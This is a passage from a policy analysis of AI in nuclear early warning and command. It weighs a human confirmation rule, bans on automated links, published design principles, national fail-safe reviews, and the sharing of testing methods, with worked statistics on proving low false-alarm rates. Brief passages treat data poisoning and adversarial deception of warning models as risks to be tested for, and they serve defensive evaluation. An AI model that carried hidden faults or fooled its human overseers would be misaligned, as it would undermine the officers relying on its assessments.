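The conditions could be met by accident. Hruby and Miller cite the risk researcher Anthony Barrett, who suggests that Perimeter might misidentify a meteorite strike as an American attack, or react to communication lines cut by terrorists. If Podvig is right about the preliminary command, neither event could trigger a launch unless leaders had connected the system, so the risk would be concentrated in a crisis.

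### Helpful automation and missile defense

Mineiro made the broadest case for automation in the CSIS debate. She considers AI appropriate for almost all of NC3 except the release of weapons, and she says the systems that produce American warnings and attack assessments already use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also notes that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. On this view, a ban on automated characterization would outlaw tools already in service and give up the time they save.

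That would be a fair objection to a ban on the software itself, but the model clause lets software classify, match, filter and calculate as fast as it can. The only delay is the officer's comparison, which partly overlaps with the time needed to assemble the conference. Mineiro herself said that AI should not replace human judgment. Paul Scharre, her opponent in the debate, doubted that an algorithm's early warning is worth much if leaders don't know whether to trust it. An officer's confirmation would give them a reason to trust the warning.

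Missile defense is harder, because an interceptor may have to fire before anyone could finish a comparison. The January 2025 executive order that began Golden Dome calls for interceptors in space to hit a missile while its engines are still burning. Suppose the engines burn for four minutes, satellites take one minute to detect the missile and establish its track, and the interceptor needs two and a half minutes to reach it. That leaves 30 seconds to decide that the object is hostile and fire. An officer could perhaps approve a recommendation in that time but could not compare it with a radar report, because no radar would have seen the missile yet. The Defense Innovation Unit's threat-synthesis software, which must be able to run without human involvement, would suit this kind of defense.

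Drafters could exempt missile defense without giving up the clause. A mistaken shot by a non-nuclear interceptor is serious, since it could hit a satellite launcher or look like an attack to a third country, but it is not a nuclear strike. The exemption should cover only non-nuclear interceptors, because the Soviet Union designed the interceptors around Moscow to carry nuclear warheads. The exemption would also need a rule about what the president is told. "We have fired at three incoming missiles" sounds like confirmation of an attack, even though it shows only that the software classified the objects as incoming missiles. A sixth paragraph could provide that the firing of interceptors doesn't confirm an attack and that no defense system may send its conclusions to leaders except through the confirming officer.

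This would oblige Golden Dome's designers to separate two streams of information that they would probably prefer to combine, since the same satellites serve both purposes. Russia has the same difficulty because, according to Ryabikhin, its early-warning, missile-defense and space-tracking systems are closely connected. Rivals may still see the exemption as a favor to Washington. Hruby and Miller point out that Americans see U.S. use of AI to track maneuvering hypersonic missiles as a way to gain warning time, while Russians see it as preparation for shooting their missiles down. Moscow and Beijing might agree that officers must confirm attacks but demand limits on Golden Dome in return for the exemption, which would turn talks on the clause into a negotiation about missile defense.

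### Whether a ban would change anything

Some skeptics think such bans address a danger that does not exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader, elected or authoritarian, would hand over the most important decision of their life to AI, and that Biden and Xi found their pledge easy to make because neither would have considered doing so. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

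This is strong evidence about the launch decision but much weaker evidence about the steps before it. A leader who would never let a machine decide might still accept its assessment that an attack was under way, particularly if it had assessed every test launch correctly for five years. Ryabikhin's account suggests that Russia automated the passing of threat levels long ago. Full automation also has American advocates. Hruby and Miller quote two military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" with responses settled in advance. The AI Frontiers article itself warns that hypersonic weapons will cut decision time to less than ten minutes, which would make their argument more attractive.

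If the skeptics are right, states would give up little by accepting the ban, and it is easier to agree on before anyone depends on the technology. Greene thinks states avoid commitments on autonomous weapons partly because they fear losing a first-mover advantage. That fear should be weaker while no one has bought a fully automated system for characterizing threats.

Outsiders largely cannot inspect software, so a state could accept the clause and ignore it. But the confirmation rule, like the standard for human judgment, protects a state that follows it even if its rivals don't. A military would see a targeting ban, by contrast, as a sacrifice if its rivals cheated.

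### Which prohibition states could accept

| Prohibition | Feasible | Negotiable | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rule | Yes, except when warning time is very short | Partly; Russia would have to change its procedures, and the United States would want missile defense exempt | Hardly, though drills and records could give some evidence |
| Link ban | Yes, if it bars only links that let warning software create a launch order | Probably, since no state has an obvious use for such a link | Only by an inspector inside a command post |
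| Targeting ban | Doubtful, because advice and selection are hard to separate | Unlikely | No |
| Retaliation ban | Yes | Yes, if Perimeter qualifies when a person can refuse | Barely; rivals can see tests but not who gave the order |

The targeting ban is the least likely to succeed. Planners already use software to calculate the effects of strikes, and no outsider could tell whether a model had proposed a target or only ranked it. Some restraint may come without an agreement. Even Mineiro found generative AI less compelling for devising a nuclear response and said it was no replacement for rigorous planning.

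Completely separating the networks physically would be expensive and might not be possible. Hruby and Miller report that in 2020 General John Hyten, then the second-ranking American officer, said nuclear command and the new command network for conventional forces would have to exchange information. Russia's newer equipment can send orders straight to missile launchers, according to Ryabikhin. A workable link ban would let machines carry an order that a person has given but forbid any connection that could let warning software create one.

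The confirmation rule would change the most, so it is harder to negotiate than the link ban. However, *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) reports that experts from all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, meeting in confidential dialogues, valued AI for early threat detection and also supported keeping humans in the loop. The model clause allows for both. It should also suit Moscow better than most Western drafts because it avoids "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control", "traceability" and "explainability", all terms that Russia objects to, according to the Arms Control Association.

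The retaliation ban is the easiest to accept, because the United States, China and several others have already promised most of it. It is also the least useful against a false warning. Negotiators could get more from it by requiring that any launch order, including one sent after the leaders are dead, come from a person who is free to refuse. Russia could sign that without dismantling Perimeter, and would be saying publicly for the first time that the officers in the bunker have a choice. The United States would have to be equally clear about what its own commanders may do if the president is killed.

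## Published design rules and national fail-safe reviews

A government can publish design principles stating how it will and won't build AI into its early warning and decision support systems, even if it rejects every ban and distrusts every rival. A principle such as "each sensor's own report will reach the officer without passing through the model" could be written directly into a contract. A pledge about launch decisions specifies only who decides, so it gives contractors no design requirements. UN resolution 80/23 already calls on nuclear-armed states to publish their policies on AI in nuclear command.

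Someone also has to check that the finished system follows the rules. The best-developed way for a state to do this alone is a fail-safe review, in which it examines how its nuclear systems could fail and how somebody could deceive or misuse them.

### Three lists to draw on

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* contains five principles, mostly advice on how to think about the problem. Lin argues that people remain the most important part of nuclear command, and that the risks of AI depend on the forces it serves, above all on whether they include missiles in silos. Lin also argues that rivals are unlikely to agree on limits that nobody could verify, and that AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for instance by flagging troubling behavior among people with access to nuclear weapons.

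Lin's other principle is that states can reduce the risks of their own AI through restraint. It is the easiest to turn into design rules because it comes with six conditions that make an application less risky. The table applies these conditions to two of the systems used earlier to compare definitions.

| Lin's condition | Learned false-track filter | Language model on evidence of attack |
|---|---|---|
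| Mistakes would do little harm | No | No |
| Companies already use something similar | Partly, in spam and fraud filters | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | Yes, if rejected tracks stay on the screen | Not after a launch from a nearby submarine |
| Someone can compare the output with a known right answer | Yes, because officers later learn which tracks were launches | Rarely, because intent is a matter of judgment |
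| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if officers still get the original reports |
| Something can stop the worst consequences of a failure | Partly, because radars may still detect a missile it discards | Only until a leader orders a launch |

Lin accepts that the conditions measure different things and don't add up to a score, but suggests that an application makes more sense the more of them it meets. Counting conditions could mislead a government, because the language model gets credit for being a popular commercial product, which is poor evidence that it can recognize a nuclear attack. A declaration would be better if it required three of the conditions for warning software: time to review, a known right answer to test against, and a system that still works without the AI.

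The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a testing plan that focuses mainly on models that confidently produce false content, people who defer to them, and attackers who plant hidden faults in training data or code. Testers would try each tool on data similar to what it would process in service, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Five agencies would write the framework, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. AI specialists would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the defense and energy departments approve nuclear requirements. The plan sets no pass mark, does not require results to be published, and would put Strategic Command in charge of assessing tools it wants to use.

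The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) comes closest to a draft declaration. The briefing grew out of talks among experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states between 2022 and 2024. The framework would require another source of input for comparison wherever probabilistic AI helps to detect threats. It would physically separate launch command from both early warning and decision support, which goes further than Kimball's link ban. People would have to assess what the AI supplies as well as control the order to launch.

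All three proposals treat a person's final approval as insufficient and rely on each state to examine its own systems. They disagree most sharply over explainability. The Future of Life Institute wants AI decisions to be explainable to operators from the start, and calls demands for transparency between rivals possibly "utopian". Lin thinks people generally cannot understand the inner workings of advanced machine learning. If Lin is right, the explainability rule would either exclude most modern AI or allow plausible stories that a model generates about its own answers. A declaration can avoid the dispute by requiring that officers see the evidence, whether or not anyone can explain the model.

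The proposals also differ on what should follow. The Future of Life Institute wants a joint declaration by the five governments and eventually an intergovernmental agency, a plan that would be nearly pointless if Lin's doubts about verification are right. But those doubts concern agreements to limit what rivals can do with AI, and they apply less to a state that publishes the restraint it has chosen for its own safety.

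### What fail-safe reviews have done

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the nuclear use of "fail-safe" to about 1958, when the US Air Force applied it to bombers that could take off on warning but would turn back unless specifically ordered to continue to their targets. A bomber whose radio failed would therefore turn back. The term now covers any safeguard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. Only the United States is known to have comprehensively reviewed its safeguards, and it has done so twice.

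Senator Sam Nunn, who later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), pressed for the first fail-safe review. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee, chaired by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, that reported in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee heard from authorities outside government, used "red teams" to attack its own reasoning, and considered dissenting views. It had to judge whether the command system could both prevent an unauthorized launch and carry out an authorized one promptly. These aims often conflict. The same problem arises in early warning, where checks that stop false alarms also delay real warnings.

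The committee considered fitting every American nuclear weapon with a device to destroy it after launch, so that a president might undo a mistake. The public still doesn't know what became of that idea. The clearest result is that the Navy put coded locks on its submarine missiles, finishing in 1996 or 1997. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen 2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps, but outsiders can trace only a few. Most of the findings are still secret, including everything on reducing risks with China. Apart from the locks, NTI found hardly any public information on how the review changed command and communications, so the review is a weak precedent for anyone who wants to know what was done about warning computers.

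Congress required the second review in December 2021, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review announced it. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* confirms that the review's mandate included warning systems. The reviewers finished in 2024. In October 2025 Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that Congress had received a briefing. NTI is more likely to know because it worked with Congress on the mandate. Berghofer also noted that the Trump administration had not said whether or how it would implement the findings.

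Both sets of reviewers were what Berghofer calls "semi-independent", meaning outsiders with access to classified information. Reviewers need clearance to inspect a warning center, but someone who has spent a career there might not question how it works.

### Reviews that look for AI

In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls for a new kind of fail-safe review in every nuclear-armed state. She doubts that reviewers can still assume, as earlier ones could, that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that a technology can be tested adequately before anyone relies on it.

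A learned model is harder to review than a coded lock. An engineer can test whether a lock opens with the right code and stays shut with the wrong one, and the result will be the same next year. A learned model may behave differently after retraining, and may fail on an event that no tester thought to try. AI also influences nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so a review limited to the command system would miss much of it. Williams adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review panel would need both kinds of expert, and few people with the necessary clearance have worked in both fields.

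Thirty-two years passed between the first American review and the end of the second. Andreasen wants the next president to make reviews a regular process. Reviews at fixed intervals are probably not enough for machine-learning software, so a state could also require one whenever it replaces or substantially retrains a model that contributes to an attack assessment.

*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) gives reviewers a starting list of risks. Some come from the technology, such as a malfunction, some come from how people use it, such as poor training, and some are strategic, such as the loss of trust between states. Bianco and Paul suggest that the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that promotes disarmament, study which of these belong in fail-safe reviews. One of their concerns is that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to manage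 without it. Reviewers could test for this by switching off the AI during a drill and seeing whether the crew can still assess an attack.

French law provides for the *Contrôle gouvernemental*, safeguards that separate the officials responsible for security from those who would carry out a launch. The government reports on it to parliament and updated it in 2024 to address new threats to vital information systems. French officials see it as specific to France and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe". In Britain, a group in the defense ministry appears to audit the vulnerability of the nuclear deterrent, but its work is secret. Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) records a defense minister, Baroness Goldie, telling the House of Lords that "we will not provide detailed comment on arrangements for its assurance". She left decisions about US reviews to the United States and offered no British equivalent.

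Interest is growing elsewhere, but mainly among former officials and scholars. In the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), five organizations, one of them Chinese, jointly call for reviews. Its signatories include a former Pakistani army chief and a former head of India's strategic forces. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, helped lead a similar appeal in 2023 but is not named in the new one.

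### Audits and public reports

The Future of Life Institute also proposes regular national inspections and audits of AI in nuclear command, because a review every few years would leave long gaps. NTI wants Congress to oversee reviews and support their main findings. Berghofer proposes that the British government tell Parliament more about its safeguards and publicly describe its secret audit group, much as France describes the police unit that guards nuclear weapons.

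None of these proposals settles who should do the auditing. Neither the office that buys a warning tool nor the command that uses it should certify it. In the United States, one candidate is GAO, which has reported on NORAD's warning computers. Britain and France would probably need a new body or wider powers for an existing one.

An annual public report could list the kinds of task AI performs, whether auditors tested each declared principle, whether the system passed, and when the next audit is due. Faults would go into a secret annex for legislators with clearance. This would be a modest amount of information, but the human-in-the-loop principle currently has no accountability mechanism, according to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026).

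### A sample declaration, sentence by sentence

A declaration that drew on these proposals might read:

> (1) We will maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, including threat characterization and attack assessment. (2) In our nuclear warning system, we use machine learning only to filter sensor data and to help officers judge whether an object is a missile. (3) When a learned model contributes to an attack assessment, the assessing officer will also receive each sensor's own report by a route that the model cannot alter. (4) Software may show a leader prepared options, in an order fixed in advance, but will not recommend one. (5) Our crews will be able to assess an attack with the learned models switched off, and will practice doing so every year. (6) Every year, auditors who do not answer to the forces operating these systems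 will test the systems against this statement, and we will publish whether the systems passed.

The first sentence borrows from the 2022 American, British and French promise and specifies what "critical" covers. A rival would learn that the state considers its own attack assessment a step that needs people, and the state's own officials could no longer treat that step as routine. Like the 2022 promise, however, the sentence does not specify how much those people must do.

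The second sentence is the most revealing. American contracts already disclose much of this information, but Washington would learn something new from a similar sentence from Moscow or Beijing. Such a sentence would also become false as soon as the military found a new use for machine learning, which would give someone inside the government a reason to object or to amend the text. This is mainly because of the words "for no other purpose", which a defense ministry would probably try to delete.

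A rival reading the third sentence could not inspect the wiring, but would know that the state had considered how a model could corrupt two sensors' reports at once. For domestic review, it is the strongest sentence in the text, because an auditor can test it by feeding the model false data and checking whether the sensors' own reports on the officer's screen stay the same.

The fourth would rule out the kind of model Vaddi imagines, which recommends a response to the president. The phrase about a fixed order is necessary because a program that lists one option first in effect recommends it. A rival would gain some assurance that an algorithm was not pushing a frightened leader toward a strike, but could not confirm it.

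The fifth sentence might slightly reduce a rival's temptation to attack the AI in a crisis, since disabling it would not blind the state. It is also the sentence most likely to lapse when budgets shrink, because the military would have to pay every year for enough trained analysts to do work that a machine normally does.

The sixth sentence gives the others some force. A foreign government would see whether the report appeared and what it concluded, and might infer something if a year's report were missing. At home, a named person would have to sign a finding that could turn out to be wrong.

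### Whether unverified declarations are too cheap to matter

Skeptics can point out that a state loses nothing by publishing a declaration it doesn't intend to follow, and Lin's argument about verification applies fully here. A declaration could even do harm. The Future of Life Institute warns that a state might deny the risks of AI in nuclear command to calm the public while investing heavily in it, and a published list of principles would be a convenient way to do that.

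A declaration would also expose American officials to congressional hearings, auditors and leaks from contractors, while Chinese and Russian officials would face little of this. A Pentagon official could reasonably object that only the United States would keep its word.

Domestic duties can change what a military builds even when no rival is watching. The Navy put locks on its submarine missiles after an internal review, although no treaty required them. This is good evidence, but senators and a defense secretary both wanted the review, and the locks were a physical item with a budget. Software rules have neither advantage by default. In the 2023 Lords debate, a published sentence did give legislators a commitment to press the government on. When Lord Reid asked whether AI was eroding human override, Goldie restated the promise of human political control. She went no further because the government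 had published nothing more. A published sentence about sensor reports would have let Reid ask a yes-or-no question.

Later documents also tend to reuse published wording. The 2022 wording reappeared in the Seoul blueprint, though the nuclear clause in the State Department's political declaration did not last. Drafting a text does not guarantee its adoption, but it gives negotiators tested language to start from.

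The value of a declaration is therefore mostly domestic, at least for the first few years. Rivals might come to trust it if the auditors' reports kept appearing, matched what the rivals' own intelligence found, and sometimes recorded failures, since rivals would not believe auditors who never reported a fault.

### Feasible, negotiable, checkable

Declared principles and reviews are the most feasible measures considered so far. The United States has carried out two reviews, and France already reports to parliament on its safeguards. The work requires people who understand both machine learning and nuclear warning and can get security clearance, and such people are scarce. A president could withdraw a declaration as easily as publish it unless Congress wrote it into the annual defense act, as it did with the weaker language of section 1638.

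Published design rules and national fail-safe reviews are attractive mainly because states can adopt them without negotiating. The European Leadership Network describes strengthened safeguards as "not requiring any negotiation, treaty, or verification". But rivals still have to understand one another's texts, and Berghofer notes that "fail-safe" is hard to translate into Chinese or Russian. If each government writes principles in its own vocabulary, diplomats may later find the texts incompatible. Berghofer suggests that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states compile a glossary of the term's meanings, and the Future of Life Institute proposes adding AI to the nuclear glossary those states already have. Russia has doubts about transparency, so it might be more willing to conduct a review than to publish a report on it.

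Rivals could check little beyond whether the reports appeared and whether public contracts contradicted them, but domestic auditors could check a great deal if the principles are testable. A government willing to publish only two of the six sample sentences should choose the third and the sixth, because an auditor can test whether sensor reports bypass the model, and the duty to publish would require the government to admit a failure.

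## Sharing how AI warning tools are tested

If a government announces that its warning system passed an audit, a rival will want to know what the auditors tested. The government could answer by sharing its methods for testing machine-learning tools, without revealing its software or results. This would restrict its military less than any prohibition, because the military could keep using whatever software it liked. But even a good test proves little about a program meant to recognize a nuclear attack.

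### What testers do

The easiest test uses recorded tracks. The Space Force's logs contain many that turned out to be missiles and far more that did not, so testers can hide some of them during training and then compare the model's answers with the known ones. They have to choose the hidden cases carefully, because if a model has trained on nine launches of one missile and is tested on the tenth, a good score may show only that it recognizes that missile. Hiding every launch of one type is a harder test, and closer to what would happen if an enemy fired a missile nobody had seen before.

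Nobody has ever attacked a country with nuclear missiles, so there are no recordings of what satellites and radars would report during the event that matters most, a launch of hundreds of missiles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concludes that developers would have to train an attack-warning model on simulated data, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that a model can do well in a laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. AI has improved greatly since 2021, but developers still have no data from a real attack.

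Testers also have to try to fool the model as an enemy would, for example by forging a heat signal that it mistakes for a missile or by disguising a real launch as a forest fire. These tests can't produce an error rate, because an enemy doesn't choose tricks at random, and the next attempt may succeed even after 10,000 have failed. An honest report would state how long the testers tried and how much they knew about the model.

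The officers need testing too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, recommends evaluating people and software together in realistic conditions. During the false alarms of June 1980, officers quickly recognized the data as false, but some confusion followed. Senators Hart and Goldwater later asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Instructors could test this with a drill that starts with a planted fault and continues with a simulated attack.

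Testers have to repeat much of this after every update, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well. They can rerun the old tests, then run the new version beside the old one for some months without showing the new version's output to officers. A model that hasn't been updated can also get worse as the world changes, for instance when companies begin launching new kinds of rocket. The specialists at the roundtable wanted testers to watch for this "model drift", and wanted fresh tests whenever a tool moved from a supporting task to a more sensitive one.

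Testing can cause a false alarm. On June 6, 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD tried to reproduce the fault of three days earlier by running its computers in the same configuration. The fault came back, Strategic Air Command's display again showed an attack, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week. GAO described the separate test site that NORAD built after the 1979 alarm as a functional equivalent of the live system, where engineers could test software to its limits. Any country testing warning software needs such a site, and its rivals have good reason to ask whether it has one.

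### Why a clean record takes 82 years

Suppose officials want to show that a model raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, the rate assumed for each sensor in the earlier example. They run the model and count the days without a false alarm.

Let *p* be the chance of a false alarm on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance of *n* days without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely, so they find the highest remaining value by setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so this highest value, called the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n*.

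To bring 3/*n* down to one in 10,000, *n* has to be 30,000 days, or 82 years. A single false alarm in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 days, or 130 years.

| What testers want to show | Trials needed without an error | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on fewer than 1 day in 1,000 | 3,000 days | 8 years |
| False alarms on fewer than 1 day in 10,000 | 30,000 days | 82 years |
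| Fewer than 1 real launch in 100 missed | 300 launches | 4 to 5 years, at five or six launches a month |
| Officers miss fewer than 1 planted fault in 100 | 300 drills | About 3 years, at two drills a week |
| Fewer than 1 accidental launch in 10,000,000 years | 30,000,000 years of operation | Impossible |

Testing would take just as long if each possible missile event, rather than each day, counted as a trial. The satellites pick up 6,500 such events a month, so the model would face 30,000 in less than five months. Judging all of them correctly would show only that it misjudges fewer than one event in 10,000, which still allows a mistake about every six weeks. One false alarm in 10,000 days means one in about 2.1 million events. Showing that takes 6.4 million events without a false alarm, which at 6,500 a month is again 82 years.

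Replaying old recordings is more useful. If a state had kept 20 years of satellite data not used in training, it could run the model through all of them in a few days. If the model raised no false alarms, the test would show that they occur less often than about once in seven years. That is well short of the target, but much better than could be shown from a new model's first months of service.

But most of those days would be easy. In the 18 months to June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. A model most needs testing on cases like these. If it judged all 147 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such cases would be 2%, so it could still be wrong about twice a year.

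The calculation is also valid only if the model and its surroundings stay the same. A military that retrained its model every year could never collect more than a year of evidence about any one version. It could argue that the new version resembles the old one, which may be true, but that claim would rest on an engineer's judgment rather than on the statistics.

The last row of the table is the goal that Saltini and Pan suggest, and nobody could ever show by experience that a state had met it. Their method of estimating the risk from each safeguard's failure rate makes the testing manageable. In the earlier example, three independent safeguards that each missed one error in 100 were enough to meet the limit, and 300 trials of each without a miss would show that they were that good. But the method works only if the safeguards fail independently. Showing directly that all three together miss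 fewer than one error in 1,000,000 would take 3,000,000 trials, so engineers would have to argue for independence from the design, such as the use of separate sensors, software and crews. Saltini and Pan concede that countries may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

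### What simulation can add

A computer can simulate 30,000 days overnight, but this can't fully replace the missing 82 years. Simulation does work very well for some tests. Testers can combine events that rarely happen together, such as a satellite launch while one radar is out of service, and check whether the software keeps up with hundreds of tracks at once. If a model raises a false alarm in response to a realistic simulated signal, they have found a fault they can fix.

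A clean record in simulation is much weaker evidence, because it bounds the error rate only for the conditions the programmers included. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one real day in 1,000 includes an event the simulator doesn't cover, and that the model mistakes a tenth of these events for an attack. The model will then raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000 even if it is perfect on every simulated day, and running more simulated days will not reveal the problem.

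Past false alarms suggest that surprises are the main danger. The Soviet designers presumably did not expect sunlight on clouds to look like five missiles. The faulty circuit of 1980 was in the equipment that turned warning data into messages for other command posts, not in the computers that analyzed the data, so a simulation of incoming missiles would have tested the wrong part of the system. Testers therefore have to include everything between the sensor and the officer's screen. By 1981 NORAD's system already had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to GAO.

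Testers can also check the simulator by simulating a past launch and comparing the result with the recording. This works for single missiles. For large attacks, the best available check is a test such as China's in December 2024, when several missiles flew in quick succession, far fewer than the hundreds that one could involve.

### Six things to exchange

States need to know what each other's terms mean, and definitions are the least sensitive thing they could exchange. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications. The American term also covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and directing forces. "False alarm" needs a definition too. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied, NORAD held 3,703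 routine conferences, 147 on possible threats, four on threats that looked serious enough to involve senior officers, and none on a confirmed attack. A diplomat could truthfully give any of those numbers as the count of false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists recommends exchanging definitions with allies and partners. Doing the same with rivals would extend the nuclear glossary that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states already have.

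After vocabulary, states could share their categories of test. A state could declare that it tests warning models for reliability, false alarms, deliberate deception, cyberattack, drift and performance with operators, the list the Federation of American Scientists gives for an American testing program. The declaration would contain no results, but a rival might notice a missing category and ask about it.

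Procedures are more revealing because they show how much care a state takes. They would cover how testers keep test data away from developers, who grades the results, and what kind of update requires a new test. The CNAS report proposes openness about testing processes and international standards for them. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute wants such standards to reach beyond American allies. Su and colleagues also call for principles on reliability testing, backed by safety standards and oversight. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests that the two countries share testing protocols for AI models in general.

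Acceptance thresholds are the error rates a state will tolerate. Saltini and Pan's limit on accidental launches is the most ambitious version. A limit for a single warning tool would be easier to apply, but a government that announced a maximum of one false alarm in 10,000 days would have to explain how it knew the tool met that standard, which it might not want to do. It could instead announce the evidence it requires, for example that a model must run without a false alarm through ten years of recordings not used to develop it before entering service.

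The United States has published some failure reports, even though such reports sound much more sensitive. Hart and Goldwater's report of October 1980 described the faulty circuit and the repairs, and any Soviet officer could have read it. States could agree to report faults only after repairing them, when the information is much less useful to an enemy. They would also have to keep records. NORAD kept no records of its equipment errors before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought that two or three a year produced false warning data. The Federation of American Scientists proposes incident reporting among the US government, AI developers and military operators. Horowitz suggests a forum, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, where governments would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning.

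The most ambitious option would be joint tests on invented data. None of these experts proposes exactly this for warning tools, though the Federation of American Scientists recommends "joint red-teaming" within the United States, in which specialists attack a system together to find its faults. Two rivals could test a simple model, using an imaginary country and imaginary missiles, after a neutral team had hidden several flaws in the model. Each side would apply its own procedures and report what it found. Each would then learn whether the other's testers were competent without learning anything about the other's real sensors.

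| What a state would share | Who has proposed something similar | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Federation of American Scientists | How officials count errors |
| Test categories | Federation of American Scientists | Which dangers the state tests for |
| Procedures | CNAS; Su and colleagues; MacCarthy and Schonander | How carefully it tests |
| Acceptance thresholds | Saltini and Pan | How much error it tolerates |
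| Failure reports | Federation of American Scientists; Horowitz | Where its systems have been weak |
| Joint tests on invented data | Federation of American Scientists, within one country | How skilled its testers are |

### Borrowing from commercial testing

Diplomats may not have to write these procedures from scratch. In 2026 Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project to find nuclear risk-reduction measures that Beijing might accept. It points out that much military AI comes from private companies, whose standards and testing practices are already partly public. An agreement can cite a public practice more easily than a classified program. Perry World House also doubts that changes in AI would quickly make agreements obsolete, because militaries adopt new technology slowly. If it is right, a list of test categories agreed now would stay relevant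 for years.

The argument fits language models well. American and Chinese officials could both cite a published method for testing whether a model invents facts, and neither would reveal a secret. It fits the Space Force's false-track filter less well, since a defense contractor built that filter from military logs and no company tests anything quite like it. The Federation of American Scientists also warns against assuming that general-purpose methods will carry over to nuclear systems, where the required reliability is probably much higher. States could therefore use the commercial method and set their own passing standard.

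Some governments also have people who know both nuclear weapons and AI testing. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, already leads part of the government's safety testing of advanced AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Those tests examine whether the models create nuclear and radiological risks, not whether a model can recognize a missile. But the staff would understand a Chinese or Russian counterpart's description of how its warning tools are tested.

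### Whether a rival's better warning is a cost

Sharing good testing methods would probably help a rival build a better warning system. Helen Toner, another speaker at the CNAS discussion, sees a precedent for such sharing in the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. By Toner's account, the United States gave this technology to the Soviet Union because nobody wanted a rogue Soviet officer to be able to fire a weapon. The comparison is imperfect because a lock does little to help a military fight, while a reliable warning system helps it launch its missiles before they are destroyed. A planner who hoped to destroy a rival's missiles on the ground would see that improvement as a loss.

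The more serious objection is that better warning might cause accidents. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that upgrading Russia's early-warning system, or sharing warning data with it in real time, was more likely to raise the risk of an accidental launch than to lower it. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It* explains that Russia then had three working warning satellites and needed at least five for minimally reliable coverage of the United States. Its leaders could not really trust the system, so they were unlikely to act on an alarm, true or false. Repairs would have added new parts to a complicated system and led people to trust it.

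A calculation shows how strong this objection is. The risk of a mistaken launch is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. The sensor in the earlier example detects 99% of attacks, and the chance of an attack on any day is one in 1,000,000. A crude assumption is that leaders who believe an alarm is 9% likely to be real will act on it 9% of the time.

| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Mistaken launches |
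|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10,000 | 1% | Once in about 2,800 years |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 9% | Once in about 3,000 years |
| 1 day in 1,000,000 | 50% | Once in about 5,500 years |

On these assumptions, a system with one-hundredth as many false alarms only halves the risk of a mistaken launch, because leaders trust it more. If they would act only when nearly certain, an excellent system might cause a mistaken launch that the poor system never would.

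The objection is weaker today than in 2006. Podvig was comparing an old system that nobody trusted with an improved one. China is now building a new system and the United States is adding machine learning to its own, so the realistic comparison is between a well-tested new system and a badly tested one, and leaders may trust both. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people overrate a new technology at first and distrust it later, once it has improved. Learning that a year without a false alarm is still consistent with a rate as high as one every 120 days might correct the early enthusiasm.

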